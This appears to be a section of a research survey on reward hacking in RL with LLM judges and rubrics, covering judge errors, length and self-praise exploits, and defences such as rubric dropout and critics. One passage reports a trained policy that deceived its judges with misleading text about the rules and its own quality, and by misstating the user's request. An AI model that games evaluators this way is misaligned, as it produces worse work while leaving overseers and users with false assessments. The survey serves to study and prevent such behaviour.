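Every judge makes mistakes, and training makes the responses that benefit from those mistakes more common. GRPO reinforces responses that earn a higher reward than the rest of their group, whether or not they are better. The result is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while quality, as measured by an independent judge, stalls or falls.

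### When reward and quality diverge

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a model exploiting a rubric reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical prompts. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell as the training judge's rose.

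Exploitation tends to come late in training because real differences in quality between responses shrink. Suppose the reward is quality plus a bonus for a confident tone, and the two vary independently. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.4 for quality and 0.1 for the bonus, the correlation between the bonus and the advantage is 0.24. If training narrows the spread in quality to 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.71.

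How soon a policy learns to exploit a bias also depends on the bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric score whenever a response had a chosen irrelevant feature. Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise. The words had been slightly more common in successful responses from the start, while self-praise had been much rarer in them. A short training run can therefore appear safe because it ended before exploitation began.

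### Meeting the letter of a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric through the judge's mistakes or through gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models regrade the responses. At each checkpoint they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

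With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers: they gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited a point the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

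A policy can still exploit an incomplete rubric when a better judge applies it. The three frontier models compared the policy trained with the stronger medical judge to its starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they couldn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

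Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Their evidence is correlational, but rubrics weighted this way clearly give a model more incentive to add content than to avoid errors. A story rubric that asks for a vivid setting, a twist and a theme would have the same problem.

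### Winning comparisons

When a judge compares two responses without a rubric, a policy can win through any feature that sways the judge, usually length. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any response more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. One policy, trained against responses from Llama-3.1-70B, still raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 43.5% at step 100 to 47.8% at step 500, while its length-adjusted win rate fell from 36.2% to 31.9%, below the untrained model's 33.6%. Such a cap still lets a policy gain by writing up to 300 words more than its opponent.

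Few experiments directly compare how models exploit scores and comparisons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems whose answers they could check. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the policy. In one run it judged each solution alone, and in another it compared two solutions and the winner received a reward of 1. With the same total number of judgments, the policy exploited the judge faster under comparison, perhaps because comparisons amplify a judge's biases as well as its sound preferences. Kenton and colleagues call the test preliminary and didn't analyse the outputs in detail.

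*ReinDriveGen* (2026) found the opposite when it trained a model that generates driving videos for 200 steps on five unusual scenarios, such as a car rolling over. Scoring each video alone brought limited improvement and sometimes visual artefacts, while comparing videos produced more realistic vehicles. Its rewards came from trained reward models, and neither experiment involved writing, so neither format has a proven advantage on subjective text.

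### Beating a fixed set of anchors

Fixed reference responses add another risk: the policy may learn habits that beat those particular responses and few others. No one has measured this directly for text. *IB-RL* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from agents that negotiate or persuade in dialogue. An agent trained against one frozen partner learned to exploit that partner's predictable behavior and performed much worse with other partners than it had in training.

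Fixed reference responses are harder to exploit in this way, because they don't change in response to the policy and each prompt has its own. But references from a single model share patterns across prompts. If they all end with a bland moral, a policy can win more often by leaving the moral out, and the reward will keep favouring that change after it has stopped mattering to readers.

Developers could detect such habits by randomly splitting each prompt's anchors in half before training and using only one half to compute the reward. If the policy's win rate is clearly higher against that half than against the other, it has learned something specific to those responses. The test would miss habits that appeal to the judge regardless of the anchor, such as writing long responses, because they raise both win rates equally.

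### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before its verdict might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They had GPT-OSS-120B score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, treated its scores as the true standard of quality, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. They then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight responses.

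Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. The training reward approached the maximum of 9 while the scores given by GPT-OSS-120B collapsed. Using a larger judge, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very fast. The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on existing responses hadn't predicted this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement was 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

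The sudden improvement came from deceiving the judge. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that all of them avoided the task and included misleading text about what the rules allowed and how good the response was. This text misled GPT-OSS-120B even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. It also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard v2, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with the benchmark's baseline. Much stronger judges now exist, and the same text may not mislead them.

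Policies also learned to exploit judges that compare responses. Liu and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter judges and rewarded each rollout for its win rate against the others in its group. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge exploited that judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge again learned to mislead evaluators, partly by misstating what the user had asked for so that the other response looked deficient. This second policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Liu and colleagues ran only a few of these experiments because training on comparisons took about six times as long as training on scores with the same hardware.

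The reasoning judges may have succeeded because they learned the same errors as their teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which would then overrate the same responses they did. Judges that learned to reason without copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning had similar agreement, at 85.1 and 86.0, but their policies scored well only with the training judge, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Mistakes among the best responses

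Errors in ranking the best responses do the most harm, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They rank the starting policy's responses from 0 to 1 by true quality. Under the same exponential weighting that Matrenok and colleagues use, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy's win rate over that policy is

∫ t(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), for u from 0 to 1

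where t(u) is the true rank of the response that gets reward u. The exponential makes the top of the range dominate. When β is 0.1, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards receives 63% of the probability, and the bottom half receives less than 1%. A perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the responses lowers it only to 89.8%, but reversing the better half lowers it to 60%.

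The theory assumes that reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good stories always get the same reward. It therefore doesn't cover the most familiar kind of exploitation, in which a model writes longer responses because the judge favours length. It also assumes that rewards are spread as evenly as quality, without ties or saturation, and that training reaches the ideal policy. The formula therefore explains why misranked top responses matter, but not how a policy learns to exploit a judge's stylistic preferences.

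Strong responses are rare in the starting policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from other models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt, then turned differences between two responses into criteria. In later rounds it repeated this with the two responses that scored highest under the revised rubric. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from several strong models. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base on health prompts, then the rubrics' accuracy on pairs with one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, counting ties as errors.

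| Source of the added criteria | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Great pairs improved accuracy mainly on the stronger responses, as the theory suggests. Varied pairs produced a better policy but did not improve that accuracy further, so something else must explain their benefit. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric or on one pair peaked early and declined rapidly, while policies trained on the varied rubrics did not decline until late in training.

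### Training and testing with similar judges

GPT-4.1 both wrote those rubrics and judged the responses to determine the win rates. This is circular, because a policy that learns to produce responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly will win even if no one else would rate them highly. HealthBench provides a partial check, since physicians wrote its criteria.

The same problem affects policies that are both trained and evaluated on win rates. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, the policy given a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3%. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5% against 8.5%. The table shows how the studies described so far checked their policies. Some used more than one method.

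| Check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same judge as in training | *MatrixReward*, *RankBuffer*, *Rubrics as Rewards* in its main evaluation |
| Different judge | Fu and colleagues, *MetaRubric*, *Rubric Dropout*, *Tournament-GRPO* for some policies |
| Different format | Mahmoud and colleagues, who removed the rubric; RRC, which added a benchmark with separate scores |
| Human raters | QUEST, *Writing-Zero*, *Rubric Curriculum RL* |

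Changing the judge isn't enough to reveal that a model is exploiting its reward. The deceptive policy still did well on Arena-Hard, even though it had never trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and the benchmark used different prompts and comparisons instead of scores. Changing what the judge is asked can reveal more, as when Mahmoud and colleagues' three models reversed their preference once they no longer had the rubric. The HealthBench score kept rising to the end of the same training run, probably because HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what a response includes.

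### Which defences work

Length control addresses only one kind of exploitation, and it doesn't always work. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, a reward model that scores length and quality separately and uses only the quality score. After PPO training with ODIN, the policy wrote responses four times as long as the starting model's and won none of its comparisons with that model. Clipping extreme scores did just as badly. Averaging the weights of several reward models did much better, reaching a length-adjusted win rate of 60.7%, but averaging win probabilities reached 70.8%. All these results come from one small model.

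Evidence is mixed on whether penalizing a policy for moving away from the starting model helps. Fu and colleagues got a higher win rate when they raised the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.1, but in the reasoning-judges study the penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting non-reasoning judges. The penalty limits useful and harmful changes alike, so a strong one also holds back real improvement.

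Changing the criteria during training has better support. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step and scores the whole group on the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion goes unrewarded on many steps. With half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. Giving more weight to criteria that separated the rollouts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, scoring 27.0% in medicine, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Each setting had one training run. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which adds criteria over time, also improved for longer than training on a fixed rubric.

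Developers can also repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does, or update the judge as the policy changes. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts.

Kenton and colleagues instead helped the judge by having a second copy of the policy criticise each solution. This critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers, and accuracy stayed high for much longer than without the critic. The critic was limited to 150 words because, in early tests without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. A critic can point to an error in a proof more decisively than to a weakness in a story, so the benefit may be smaller for creative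 writing.

Early stopping could achieve much of what these methods do. In *Rubric Dropout*, the best checkpoints with and without dropout were about equally good, so the benefit of dropout came after the peak. But the peak is hard to find. To locate it, Mahmoud and colleagues sample responses with the rubric shown, then measure how much less likely the policy is to write them from the prompt alone. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. But the three-model score also depends on the rubric, so the method may not detect a policy that satisfies the rubric but displeases readers.

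Human checks avoid that dependence, although none of these studies tested them as a stopping rule. With 200 human comparisons at each of two checkpoints, the difference in win rate has a standard error of about five points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a decline of two or three points. Reading the responses takes less effort and can reveal a new pattern sooner. If 5% of responses share an obvious exploit, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.
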